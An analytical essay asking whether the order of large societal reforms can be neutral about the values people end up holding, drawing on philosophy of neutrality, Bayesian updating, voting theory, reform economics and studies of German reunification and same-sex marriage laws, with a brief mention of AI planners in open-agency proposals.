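# Can any ordering of societal changes be neutral about people's future values?

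## What it would mean for an ordering to be neutral

A society that plans several large changes, such as reforming its schools, admitting a new technology and rebuilding its welfare system, has to decide which comes first. Cost and readiness usually bear on the decision. It may also matter that people who have lived through one change could judge the next one differently from people who have not. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have long written about institutions that shape the wants by which people judge them. The narrower question here is whether any order of carrying out a fixed set of changes could be neutral about what people come to value, or whether whoever picks the order also picks, to some degree, the values.

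The planner is whoever proposes or chooses the order, whether a government, an expert body or an AI system. Three changes can be ordered in six ways, and five changes in 120.

Advice to planners in this position often favours making changes gradually, one at a time and years apart, so that people can judge each change by values that have adapted to the last. This is sensible, but it leaves the order open. The more fully people's values adapt to each change, the more the order can affect how they judge later ones. By the third change, the public's values are partly a product of the first two, and would have been somewhat different had the planner started with another change.

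In AI safety, the question arises from proposals for dividing work between people and AI systems. Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, argues that for large, consequential tasks people should use "open agencies", in which AI systems plan and implement under human guidance, rather than a single opaque agent. The planning models take goals as prompts, and their plans exist outside the models in a form that people can read. The researcher davidad sketched a related design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He added in March 2024 that his later programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely superseded the draft, though he still counted it as an open agency architecture. Readable plans guard against hidden steps but do less to address the effects of their order. If a system proposes twenty years of reforms and people vote on each step in turn, they may understand every step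 and still approve the fourth because of values they acquired through the first three. The same steps in another order might also win every vote, yet leave the public wanting different things.

### Two changes, two orders

In an invented example, Change A is a guaranteed income. The state pays every adult enough that they can work fewer hours, and many people spend the freed time on their families. Change B is artificial companions, software that people talk to and live with as they would a friend or partner. The value in question is how much weight people give to family and local ties relative to individual choice. Someone who gives those ties a lot of weight turns down a better job in another city to stay near ageing parents, while someone who gives them little weight takes the job and feels no need to apologise.

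This case does not forecast the effects of either policy, because opposite stories about the order are about equally easy to tell. In one, A comes first and people have ten years of longer evenings with their relatives. By the time companions go on sale, most people already have company and treat the companions as gadgets. If B comes first instead, people get used to company that makes no demands, and when the income arrives, they spend it on living alone. In the reverse story, ten years of longer evenings with relatives leave people desperate to talk to anyone outside the family.

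### What counts as a change in values

Values here are what people care about and how much. Economists and decision theorists usually speak of preferences, meaning a person's ranking of options.

In *Axiological Futurism*, John Danaher argues that even if a timeless set of moral truths exists, people's awareness of those truths and their attitudes towards them have shifted over time. Family loyalty could have a fixed worth, for example, and people could still come to see it more or less clearly. People sometimes stay committed to the same abstract value, such as friendship or justice, but change their idea of what it involves. Danaher also separates the study of how values will change from the study of how they should. Whether an ordering is neutral is mostly a question of the first kind. If putting B first leaves people with less regard for family, that does not by itself show that anything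 has gone wrong.

In 1967 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher listed several ways in which a society's values can change, and *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) takes up the list. People can acquire a value, abandon one, rescale one against others, extend one to new things, or revise the standard for living up to it. A value can also pass to different parts of society. The A and B case is an example of rescaling, because people still care about both family and choice but change how much of one they would give up for the other.

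Real sequences would be messier, as two of Nickel's categories show. In what he calls emergent change, people (often young ones) adopt values for a setting so new that these values don't replace old ones, as some teenagers did in the 1990s when they went online and came to prize open access. Children who grow up with companions might likewise form ideas about loyalty to a companion on which their parents have no view at all. In differential change, values change differently across groups within a society, which complicates any test of neutrality. Suppose both orders leave the national average weight on family unchanged, but under one order mainly the old care about family and under the other mainly the young do. The averages would be the same, but it seems better to compare person by person and conclude that the orders had different effects.

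Behaviour can also mislead us about what people value. Nickel discusses a country whose speakers switch from the formal pronoun to the informal one. Some of them may still value formality and hierarchy, and switch only because the formal pronoun now sounds unnatural. By the same reasoning, people in a country full of artificial companions may still value family.

### Four senses of "neutral"

Since the 1970s, political philosophers have argued over whether the state should be neutral between rival conceptions of the good, or views of what makes a life worth living. Their distinctions apply fairly well to orderings, with some changes. Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) starts from a schema in which a state adopts a policy with certain intentions and can expect it to have certain effects. One can look for neutrality in the intentions, the policy or the effects.

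An ordering is *neutral in aim* if the planner did not choose it for its effect on people's values, whatever that effect is. The idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just state does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive view of life over another, at least in its basic institutions. He thought a state could not in practice be neutral in its effects, because no society has room for every way of life. A religion that can survive only by running the state and suppressing its rivals will dwindle under free institutions, and Rawls did not consider that an injustice to its believers.

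Suppose the planner puts companions first because the software is ready, while the income needs a payments office that will take three years to build. This ordering is neutral in aim because the planner didn't consider values in choosing it. But if it does lower the weight people give to family, it is not neutral in effect.

Patten thinks tests of intention count too many policies as neutral. Legislators might establish the majority's church only because they expect an official church to make the state look more legitimate and so more effective. They have no opinion on whether its doctrines are true and don't intend to favour the religion for its own sake, yet most people would call the policy plainly partial. A planner could likewise put the family-minded last every time, always for a sound administrative reason. Patten also separates a policy's aim from its justification. A planner might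 put A first because they believe family life is the better life, without meaning to convert anybody. That ordering is neutral in aim as defined here, but its justification rests on a judgement about how people ought to live.

An ordering is *neutral in effect* if choosing it over another makes no difference to the values people end up with. This is easier to satisfy than the neutrality of effects that philosophers discuss for the state, which compares a policy's effects with some background condition. Patten points out that nearly every policy fails that test. Even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to keep their members than it would be if the law stopped members from leaving. By contrast, an ordering only has to lead to the same values as the other orderings of the same changes. If changes A and B affect values independently, both orders are neutral in effect,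 even if the resulting society barely resembles the old one. With just two changes, either both orders are neutral or neither is, so neutrality in effect gives a planner no reason to choose one over the other.

An ordering can be neutral in effect whatever the planner's motives. A planner might put A first in the hope of strengthening families, but if the order happens to make no difference, the ordering is neutral in effect though not in aim. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa 2010) describes a similar distinction drawn by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a critic of state neutrality. Someone who affects two parties equally, for whatever reason, shows "by-product neutrality". "Principled neutrality" requires that they act as they do because the effect is equal.

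Raz also distinguished people's chances of living by the ideal they already have from the likelihood that they will adopt one ideal over another. Neutrality in effect, as defined here, concerns adoption. Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, thought liberals could not achieve neutrality about adoption and did not need to, but he considered neutrality about people's chances of living by their present ideals realistic. He may be right about states in general. He is less clearly right about a planner choosing between two orders, because for some pairs of changes the planner can be neutral about adoption without any effort.

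An ordering is *neutral in treatment* if it helps or hinders the holders of each set of values equally, even if some of those values then gain followers. This sense is the closest to Patten's own proposal. Patten pictures a philanthropist who can either give two worthy projects whatever will make them equally successful or give each the same sum. Neutral treatment resembles the second policy. A town that opens its field to any team sport treats softball and cricket players alike, even if it has too few cricketers to play a game. A town that taxed the goods of one way of life at 15 per cent and those of its rival at 25 per cent would not be treating them alike, even if the tax led nobody to switch from one to the other.

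Any number of clubs can sign up for the playing field, but only one change can go first. If A goes first, family-minded people get what they wanted and the others wait. The planner could try to make up for this through what Patten calls evenhandedness, as when a town that builds a skateboard park also provides comparable facilities for other tastes. Until companions are introduced, the planner might spend an equal sum on things that independent-minded people already value, such as small flats and evening classes. That ordering is arguably neutral in treatment, but it is not neutral in effect if ten years of A still win people over to family life. If the planner didn't provide the flats and classes, and the order made no difference to anyone's final values, the ordering would be neutral in effect but not in treatment, much like the unequal tax.

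This sense of neutrality is disputed. De Vries (2020) argues that states cannot simply avoid giving conceptions of the good unequal advantages, and that "hands-on" neutrality fails to respect citizens' moral equality, whether it is applied to resources or to welfare. De Vries does accept lotteries under limited conditions. Iwasa's objection is arithmetical. If one person wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6, the state can supply 1 unit, which is equally far from both. If a third person wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The arithmetic is right, but it measures only how far each person's result is from what they want. It therefore counts against a planner who seeks a compromise level of family feeling to suit everybody, but not against a town that gives every club the same right to the field.

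A different problem seems more serious for orderings. Patten cares about equal treatment because people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold. It is clear enough which conception that is when the decision is about a field or a tax, but over a sequence of changes, the conception people hold changes too. The planner can treat everyone fairly at each step by the values they hold then, but they will hold different values by the next step. Patten's neutrality does not protect a way of life from losing its followers, and he does not claim that it does.

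An ordering is *neutral against a baseline* if it produces the values people would have come to hold without the planner. Suppose that, without a planner, firms would have sold companions years before any parliament agreed on an income. A planner who puts B first then matches the baseline. The ordering is still not neutral in effect if putting A first would have left more people attached to their families. It may not be neutral in aim either. A planner who picks B first because it reproduces the values people would have reached anyway has picked it for its effect on values, which neutrality in aim rules out by definition. The planner can avoid this only by having some other reason to copy the order events would have taken, such as deference to the market, and accepting whatever values result.

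Raz's doubts apply most strongly here. He argued that whether someone acts neutrally depends on the baseline used to judge them, that rival baselines are always available, and that there is no rational ground for preferring one. Iwasa also reports a separate argument of Raz's, that helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral. Uruguay had no dealings with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose it could have sold both sides a commodity that only one of them was short of. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay has to start shipping the commodity to stay neutral, whereas on the ordinary understanding, shipping it would breach neutrality. Sadurski replied that the warring parties' rational expectations determine which course is neutral, since each side had gone to war with some idea of who would supply it. Iwasa, who takes Raz's side, answers that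 expectations can vary with people's assumptions even when the circumstances are the same.

Sadurski was answering the Uruguay example, but his reply also has some force against the argument about baselines, at least for orderings where expectations are public. If parliament has already legislated for the income to begin next spring, putting companions ahead of it departs from a definite baseline, and Raz's claim that no baseline is ever better than another looks too strong. But a planner at the start of a long programme seldom has such a statute. "Without the planner" might mean that the income never comes, that another government introduces it, or that both changes happen whenever the votes and the technology allow. Each of these baselines leads to a different judgement of the same ordering.

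Iwasa ends with a more general objection, taken from the legal scholar Michael Perry, that nobody can justify neutral politics neutrally, because arguing for it already means siding with one conception of politics against others. Patten can accept this. On his view neutrality derives from other values, and a party can have entirely partial reasons for it, as when a country stays out of a quarrel between two neighbours to keep the friendship of a third. He also treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons sometimes outweigh. A planner, too, can have non-neutral reasons for wanting a neutral ordering, and sometimes better reasons for giving it up.

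### Three claims that are easy to run together

Discussion of sequencing can slide between three claims:

1. Every ordering affects values.
2. Different orderings affect values differently.
3. Whoever picks an ordering steers people's values.

It is close to a truism that changes as large as a guaranteed income and artificial companions will affect people's values in any order, but different orders need not affect them differently. Suppose the income raises the weight people give to family by a fixed amount, the companions lower it by a fixed amount, and each does so whatever people valued beforehand. Both orders then change people's values along the way, but people end up with the same values in either case.

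The two orders lead to different results only if one change alters how people respond to the other. For example, the income might make people warier of companions, or the companions might change what people do with the income. Whether either happens is a question about psychology and institutions, and answering it takes evidence about those particular changes. Even in the nudging literature's example of a cafeteria manager who has to put some dish at the front, the placement influences what people eat only because diners respond to what they see first.

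Even if the orders lead to different values, the planner may not be steering. Perhaps only one order was feasible, because the income depends on tax revenue from the sale of companions. Perhaps the planner chose the order at random, or could not predict what either order would do. Such a planner affects people's values without guiding them in any direction. Some would still call that steering, and the word is loose enough to allow it, but it is a much weaker charge than the one people usually have in mind.

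This kind of ignorance does not last, though. Once a competent adviser has told the planner that introducing companions first will loosen family ties, a planner who does so anyway for the sake of the payments office foresees this effect but does not intend it. Rawls's distinction between what a state intends and what it brings about would count such a planner as neutral. Patten's case of the established church suggests the opposite. The better a planner is at prediction, the more of its choices will have effects it foresees but does not intend, and a superhuman planner could rarely claim ignorance.

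## When the order of changes alters where values end up

We can think of a change in society as an operation that turns the values people hold before it into the values they hold afterwards. Operations commute when doing them in either order gives the same result. For example, adding 3 and adding 5 commute, but adding 3 and doubling do not. Two orders of the same societal changes lead to the same values exactly when the effects of the changes commute.

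Let v be the weight people give to family, on a scale from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. Suppose the guaranteed income (Change A) moves v 40 per cent of the way to 1, and artificial companions (Change B) move it 40 per cent of the way to 0. If A comes first, v rises to 0.7 and then falls to 0.42. If B comes first, v falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.58. The second change moves v more because v has further to go. Companions, for example, lower v by 0.28 (40 per cent of 0.7) if they come second, but by 0.2 (40 per cent of 0.5) if they come first.

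More generally, let A pull v toward a point p with strength a, and let B pull it toward q with strength b. A pull of strength a turns v into (1 − a)v + ap, so the two orders give:

- A then B: (1 − a)(1 − b)v + (1 − b)ap + bq
- B then A: (1 − a)(1 − b)v + (1 − a)bq + ap

Subtracting one line from the other leaves ab(p − q), so the gap between the orders is ab times the distance between p and q. In the example, the gap is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1, or 0.16. The starting value drops out, so the order makes the same difference to someone who began at 0.1 as to someone who began at 0.9. The gap disappears if both changes pull toward the same point, and it is small if the pulls are weak. With two pulls of 10 per cent, it would be only 0.01. In a longer programme, each change has less effect on the final value as more changes follow it. If five changes each have strength 0.4, the point the last one pulls toward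 has a weight of 40 per cent in the final value, and the point the first one pulls toward has a weight of about 5 per cent.

Fixed additions commute in the middle of the scale. If the income adds 0.2 to v and companions subtract 0.2, someone who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.5 in either order. This breaks down near the ends of the scale. Someone who starts at 0.9 can rise only to 1, so they end at 0.8 if the income comes first and 0.9 if companions do. Pulls are probably more realistic than fixed additions, since people who are already devoted to their families have little room to become more so. A planner with five changes can check the ten pairs instead of comparing all 120 orders. If every pair commutes at every value of v, all the orders give the same result, because swapping neighbours can turn any order into any other.

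The gap of 0.16 also need not last. The calculation applies each change once, but the state keeps paying the income and firms keep selling companions. If both changes act again in each later decade, in the same order in both societies, the gap shrinks to 0.06 after one decade and 0.02 after two. The order still matters to people who live through those decades, but it has a lasting effect only if something stops the two societies from converging.

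### When people can refuse a change

Under stepwise consent, each change goes ahead only if people accept it by the values they hold at the time. The order can then determine where values end up, even when the effects of the changes commute. Take the fixed additions again, where the income (A) adds 0.2 to v and companions (B) subtract 0.2. Suppose people accept the income only if v is at least 0.4, because those who care little about family see no reason to pay for longer evenings at home. They accept companions only if v is at most 0.6, because family-minded people find the idea distasteful. At 0.5, the public would accept either.

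If the planner offers the income first, people accept it, v rises to 0.7, and they refuse the companions. If the planner offers the companions first, people accept them, v falls to 0.3, and they refuse the income. The final values differ by 0.4, two and a half times the gap that the pulls produced, and the two societies also have different institutions. Yet people endorsed every change the planner made. Without the votes, both changes would have gone ahead and v would have returned to 0.5 in either order.

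This gap does not close by itself, because people at 0.7 will refuse companions next year too, for the same reason. If people had voted on both changes on the same day, before either had taken effect, they would have approved both. The difference comes from letting values change between votes, which is what advocates of gradual change recommend. This is a difficulty for any proposal to treat stepwise consent as a neutral rule.

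Whether the order matters depends heavily on the thresholds. If people accepted the income at any v above 0.2 and companions at any v below 0.8, both changes would pass in either order and the order would make no difference. Consent makes the order decisive only when the first change shifts people's values so far that they would reject the second. In a real electorate, the first change only has to shift enough voters to turn the majority against the second.

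### Decisions made between the changes

Suppose nobody votes and the additions commute, so v returns to 0.5 in either order. Between the two changes, v is still 0.7 under one order and 0.3 under the other, and people make decisions during those years. If the country is rebuilding its housing at the time, a public at 0.7 might ask for houses with room for three generations, while a public at 0.3 might ask for single flats. The second change brings v back to 0.5 in both cases, but the buildings last eighty years. Children who grow up living with their grandparents may well think differently about family from children who see theirs twice a year.

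The order of changes affects decisions that are not on the planner's list, such as whether to have a child, write a right into the constitution or keep teaching a minority language. The order determines which values people hold when they make these decisions, and the decisions can go on to affect values after the original difference in values has gone. If two changes are only a month apart, people have little time between them to make such decisions and carry them out.

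Reformers sometimes want this kind of permanence. Economists who advised on the 1990s move from central planning to markets disagreed about whether to reform all at once or in stages. Roland, in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, points out that both camps were trying to make reform irreversible. Advocates of the "big bang" hoped that speed would constrain the next government, while gradualists hoped to order the stages so that each created groups with an interest in the next. Both camps wanted decisions made under one set of political conditions to survive into another, though neither was trying to shape people's values.

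### Changes that only inform

The best case for neutrality comes from the theory of learning. Suppose each change affects people only by giving them information, such as what long evenings with relatives are like or how it feels to come home to a machine. On the standard Bayesian account, when someone learns E, their new confidence in a claim H is the probability they already gave H on the assumption that E is true. Once they also learn F, their confidence in H is its probability given both E and F. They would end up with the same confidence if they learned F first, because they would still be assuming that both are true.

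Suppose a man gives even odds that people are less lonely when they live near their families. His experience of the income triples those odds, and his experience of companions halves them. Whichever comes first, he ends at odds of 3 to 2, or 60 per cent. If he cares throughout about not being lonely, and values family only so far as it helps with that, the weight he gives to family will also be the same in either order. Multiplying odds by a fixed number adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, so Bayesian learning is the case of fixed additions on a different scale, one with no upper or lower limit.

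This argument covers any number of changes and any starting beliefs, but it assumes that people learn definite propositions, and experience is often vaguer than that. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence, in which experience gives a person a new probability for some proposition and the person adjusts their other beliefs to fit. As usually stated, the rule can produce different final beliefs when the same experiences come in a different order. If one experience sets someone's confidence in a proposition at 80 per cent and another sets it at 30, they end with whichever figure came last.

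When the two experiences bear on different questions, Jeffrey's rule gives the same result in both orders if and only if each experience leaves the probabilities for the other question unchanged, a condition called Jeffrey independence. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, thinks that people who are troubled when the order matters have usually misdescribed what a person learns. The figure of 80 per cent reflects everything the person knew before as well as the new experience, so the same experience should not be expected to produce 80 per cent again if it comes later. Following work by Hartry Field in 1978, Wagner measures what someone has learned by the ratio of their new odds to their old odds. If each experience has the same ratio in both orders, the final probabilities are the same.

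The same problem comes up when people learn from each other's opinions. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) consider a reader who is 40 per cent confident that a candidate will win and then reads an equally well-informed columnist who says 80. Splitting the difference moves the reader halfway to the columnist's figure, to 60 per cent. Under this rule, the order in which someone reads two columnists affects their final opinion. Multiplying the reader's odds by the columnist's gives about 73 per cent instead. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules that meet four fairly mild conditions, only this multiplication guarantees the same final opinions in either order.

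Their worked example adds a second columnist, who is 60 per cent confident about a candidate for another seat. The reader starts at 50 per cent on that candidate and thinks the two results are linked. If the reader multiplies odds, they end about 72 per cent confident in the second candidate whichever column they read first. If they instead average their confidence with each columnist's, they end at 59 per cent when they read about the first candidate first, and at 63 per cent in the other order. The order would therefore affect the final views of people who average their opinions, even if they only ever exchanged information.

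A more serious difficulty for a planner is that the evidence can depend on the order. Pettigrew and Weisberg allow for this with the case of a touchy pundit, who gives a serious opinion if consulted first but is so insulted at coming second that they adopt wild views. Societal changes could easily make evidence depend on order too. People who get companion software first may stay home with it during the hours that the income later frees, and never find out what they would have thought of long evenings with their relatives. Their reasoning isn't at fault, but they have less evidence, or different evidence, because an earlier change altered where they looked.

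*Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism* (Cassell 2019) revisits Marc Lange's defence of Jeffrey's rule. Lange argued that when updates do not commute, reversing the order of the evidence does not reverse the order of the experiences behind it. On that view the rule is not at fault, because the two sequences contain different experiences. This may justify the rule, but it doesn't help a planner much. Receiving an income after ten years with a companion is probably a different experience from receiving it before, and the planner can reverse only the order of the changes.

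Some value changes also don't come from learning. The man in the example cared about loneliness throughout. If living with companions made him stop minding being lonely, no new fact would explain the change, and the Bayesian result would not apply.

### Votes and reforms when preferences stay fixed

Order can matter even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a third of voters rank three policies X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. If the chair puts two policies to a vote and then pits the winner against the third, the policy left until last always wins, so the chair can get any of the three by choosing the order.

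In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, the American political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976) showed that whoever sets the agenda can usually lead voters from almost any policy to almost any other. His model covers policies that vary along two or more dimensions, such as the level of tax and the share spent on defence. Each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whatever is closer to it. Unless these ideals happen to balance so that one policy beats all others, some majority will always prefer a move away from the current policy, and a different majority will then prefer a further move. The agenda setter can therefore reach a distant policy through a series of majority votes. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences and found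 that an agenda could even end at a policy that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

The theorem assumes conditions that strongly favor the agenda setter. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that the setter must know every voter's preferences and be free to make any number of proposals, however far apart. Voters must choose the option they prefer in each round, however slight the preference, without thinking ahead. If the setter must announce the whole agenda in advance and voters do think ahead, the setter can reach far fewer outcomes. If the final vote includes the existing policy, as it normally does in British and American legislatures, the setter can obtain only something that a majority prefers to that policy.

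Feld and colleagues also show that majorities tend to pull policy toward the centre. They measure the strength of this pull with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' ideal points in half. When the yolk is small, leading voters away from the centre takes a very long agenda or one that swings wildly back and forth. If each proposal can differ only a little from the last, moving policy outward is even harder, and it gets harder the further out the policy already is.

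A planner with a fixed list of changes has less freedom than McKelvey's agenda setter, who can invent proposals, but it may have more if the changes alter what people want. The pull toward the centre in Feld and colleagues' model depends on voters' ideal points staying fixed. If each reform draws people's ideals toward the society it creates, the centre moves with policy, and a series of small steps that would have stalled might continue. A planner that could predict people well would also come closer than any committee chair to knowing all their preferences.

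In McKelvey's setting, proposals are alternatives to each other. Reforms more often build on each other, and then the order matters because early reforms change who supports later ones. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, model large economic reforms in which people don't know how well the package will work overall or whether they will gain from it themselves. The government chooses the speed and sequence of the reforms. A gradual package can be easier to start, because people can see how the first part turns out before they commit to the rest. They conclude that a good sequence creates constituencies for further reform. Suppose a popular reform comes first and will survive only if an unpopular one follows. People who gained from the first may accept the second to keep what they have gained. If the unpopular reform had come first, they might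 have stopped there. In the working-paper version, Dewatripont and Roland add that gradual reform can be harder to reverse, because it can encourage more investment.

Revealing some of the winners first can lead people to stop a reform. Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 will gain from a reform and 40 will lose by the same amount, but nobody knows who will gain. Everyone has a 60 per cent chance of gaining, so everyone supports it. If the first stage reveals 30 of the winners, only 30 of the other 70 people will gain, so each of them has a 43 per cent chance and reason to vote for stopping. If the first stage reveals 30 of the losers instead, each of the other 70 has an 86 per cent chance and reason to carry on. People have the same preferences in both sequences, but the town adopts the full reform only in the second. If living under the reform affects what people care about, the town's values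 will differ too.

### Norms and preferences that adapt

How readily people go along with a change also depends on what they see others doing. France outlawed duelling in 1626, but its officers still fought thousands of duels in the last thirty years of Louis XIV's reign. Acemoglu and Jackson (2014), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, use this history to introduce a model of laws that conflict with existing norms.

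In the model, a law is a cap on some behaviour, such as how much tax a business evades. Each person has a preferred level of that behaviour but loses out when their conduct differs from that of the person they deal with. The state catches few offenders by itself and depends on people to report those they deal with, but only people who obey the law can do this. Each person chooses their conduct once, when young, and then deals with one person from the previous generation and one from the next.

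Suppose the government suddenly imposes a cap far below what people are used to. Older people have broken no law, because their conduct was legal when they chose it, so they could report the young. They don't, because a report would force the younger partner down to the cap and leave the two badly mismatched. The young expect no reports, so all of them break the law. Lawbreaking then falls somewhat as those who never wanted to evade much start to comply, but some people in every later generation still break the law.

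If the government lowers the cap in small steps instead, each generation can obey without falling far out of line with the one before, and its conduct becomes the norm the next generation adjusts to. After a finite number of steps, the country reaches the same strict law with everyone obeying throughout. Acemoglu and Jackson prove this sharp contrast for a restricted case, in which the state detects very little lawbreaking on its own, people care far more about matching others than about their own tastes, and they look only to the previous generation. They expect the general connection between norms and laws to hold more widely.

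The comparison is mostly about pace, but an extension with two laws suggests that order matters too. In this extension, anyone who breaks either law can't report others. A very strict law on one behaviour then leads people to break the other law more, while a law about as strict as the existing one leads them to break it less. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of a harsh law on small-scale drug offences, which could leave a neighbourhood with few people able to report theft. They do not model the two laws arriving one after the other, but a government that began with the drug law would presumably find a later law on theft harder to enforce. People's conduct changes in the model but their underlying tastes stay fixed, so it supports a claim about values only if people come to care about what they have grown used to doing.

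In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker models people whose preferences come to suit whatever they currently consume. He calls preferences "adaptive" if someone who prefers a new situation while used to the old one still prefers it after getting used to it. In his example, a person living in Berlin would rather live in Paris, and prefers Paris even more after moving there.

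This makes situations hard to compare, since a person might prefer A when used to A and B when used to B. Von Weizsäcker asks instead whether a person could get from one to the other through a series of steps, each an improvement by the preferences they hold when taking it. He proves that under certain conditions such a series never returns to its starting point. The proof is easiest to follow if we assume that satisfaction is measurable and that people get the most from any situation once they are used to it. Each step they accept raises their satisfaction immediately, and getting used to the result raises it further or leaves it unchanged, so they cannot end up back where they started.

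If this holds for societies, a planner who obtains consent at every step could not lead people back to where they started. But von Weizsäcker himself gives a counterexample with three situations. Someone used to A ranks them B, A, C. Someone used to B ranks them C, B, A, and someone used to C ranks them A, C, B. These preferences are adaptive, but the person willingly goes from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. He excludes such cases by assuming, among other things, that people choose between bundles of goods that can vary by small amounts. Large reforms tend not to vary in this way. A country can introduce a guaranteed income at various levels, but it is harder to imagine a continuous range between a society with artificial companions and one without. The counterexample may therefore be closer to a planner's situation than the theorem is.

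Even if a series of improvements cannot go in a circle, it can end in different places. In the simplest version of von Weizsäcker's theory, a person with a given budget ends up consuming the same things whatever preferences they started with. He then considers a person with two possible stable points and a threshold between them. Someone who starts on one side settles at the better point, while someone who starts on the other settles at the worse one and sees no small change that would be an improvement. An early change that moves people across the threshold could therefore affect them permanently, even if its immediate influence was slight. Von Weizsäcker suspects that health care financing works like this. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system. He thinks people in two of the three countries would be better off under another system once they got used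 to it, but that none of the three would vote to switch.

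## Evidence that the order of reforms affects what people value

Researchers have plenty of evidence that institutions shape what people value, but far less on whether the order of changes matters. The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. Even if two changes each shift values a lot, their combined effect may be the same in either order.

### How far institutions shape values

The division of Germany was close to an experiment. The wartime Allies set the border through bargaining and according to where their armies stood in 1945, so Germans had not chosen their side based on their opinions of the state. East Germans then lived under communism for about 45 years, and from 1990 both halves of the country lived under the western system.

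Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared East and West Germans' answers to a household survey in 1997 and 2002 about who should provide financial security in unemployment, illness and old age, for families, and for people who need care. They had about 11,400 responses from West Germans and 7,000 from East Germans. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to answer "only the state" or "mostly the state" than West Germans with similar incomes, jobs and families. Among people born in 1930 or earlier, the gap was 21 to 49 points, depending on the question. Among those born after 1975, who had known communism only as children, it was 3 to 11 points. Older West Germans tended to favour the state less than younger ones did, so age alone doesn't explain the pattern.

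Part of the gap may have other causes. Around 3 million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and if those who disliked state intervention were the most likely to leave, the East would have become more favourable to the state without anyone changing their mind. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if migration alone had produced the gap, the views of the same individuals should not have converged over time, but between 1997 and 2002 they did. That seems right, though migration could still account for some of the difference. The East was also poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country, and when the two economists allowed for these factors, the gap shrank by about a quarter. By the time of the first survey, seven years after reunification, many East Germans had lost their jobs, which may have affected their views.

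Support for democracy also appears to grow with experience of it. The economists Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln (2015) analysed 380,000 survey responses collected in 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. They compared people in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. About 8.5 extra years of democracy made as much difference to support as having a secondary rather than a primary education. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time*, people get used to dictatorships in a similar way. The main difficulty is that, within one country and year, the time someone has spent under a system depends largely on their age, so the estimate's reliability depends on how well the method separates the effects of experience from those of ageing.

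Causation could also run from values to institutions. Countries whose people prize self-expression tend to be more democratic, and some political scientists have concluded that such values lead to democracy. Dahlum and Knutsen, in *Democracy by Demand*, found no support for this after accounting for lasting differences between countries, gaps in the sample and possible reverse causation. They did find signs that living under democracy strengthens self-expression values.

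None of these studies compares orders, but the German one offers indirect evidence. The gap in values that communism opened narrowed once everyone lived under one system. It would have stayed the same size if institutions simply added fixed amounts to people's values, so the narrowing fits the idea that institutions pull values toward some point. When two institutions pull toward different points, their combined effect depends on which comes first. This is a modest reason to expect that order matters, at least for a while.

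### Evidence that comes closer to order

Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004, and 34 other US states and Washington, D.C. followed before the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in June 2015. The remaining 15 states had not legalised it before the ruling. *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) used these differences between states to study how laws affect attitudes. Its main data came from 949,664 people who took tests of bias on a public website between 2005 and 2016. It also used an election survey with 10,870 respondents.

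In US states that legalised same-sex marriage locally, anti-gay bias was already falling, and it fell about twice as fast afterwards. In the 15 states that had not legalised it before the federal ruling, bias had also been falling but rose after the ruling. One possible explanation is that a local law prepares people for a national one, which otherwise causes resentment.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because it sets states that had two changes against states that had one. No state could legalise locally after the federal ruling, since the ruling left nothing to legalise. The two groups of states also differed from the start. In McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019), the psychologist Eric Hehman, a co-author of the study, grants that laws and attitudes may each have influenced the other. He suggests that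 the 15 states had not yet reached a tipping point of support. If so, the problem was that people there weren't ready for the ruling, and a few more years of changing opinion might have prepared them as much as a local law would have. The website's users also chose to take the test, so those who took it after the ruling may have differed from those who took it before.

Other researchers have confirmed the effect of local laws more often than the backlash. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* describes similar results from Europe, where attitudes toward gay people also improved faster after legalisation. *Backlash or a Positive Response?* compares surveys from before and after the 2015 ruling in Nebraska, where same-sex couples could not marry until then, and reports significantly higher support for same-sex marriage afterward. This doesn't strictly contradict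 Ofosu and colleagues, who measured bias against gay people rather than support for a policy. Someone can come to accept a law without feeling warmer toward the people it benefits, or the reverse.

LSE's *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) describes an experiment that also counts against a general backlash. Researchers randomly assigned people invented news stories to read. In one story a state court legalised gay marriage, in another the legislature did, and others covered a pride parade or gun control. The researchers found no backlash, even among evangelical Christians and others whom earlier work had identified as likely to react badly. Random assignment strengthens this evidence, but reading about a law is a much weaker exposure than living under it.

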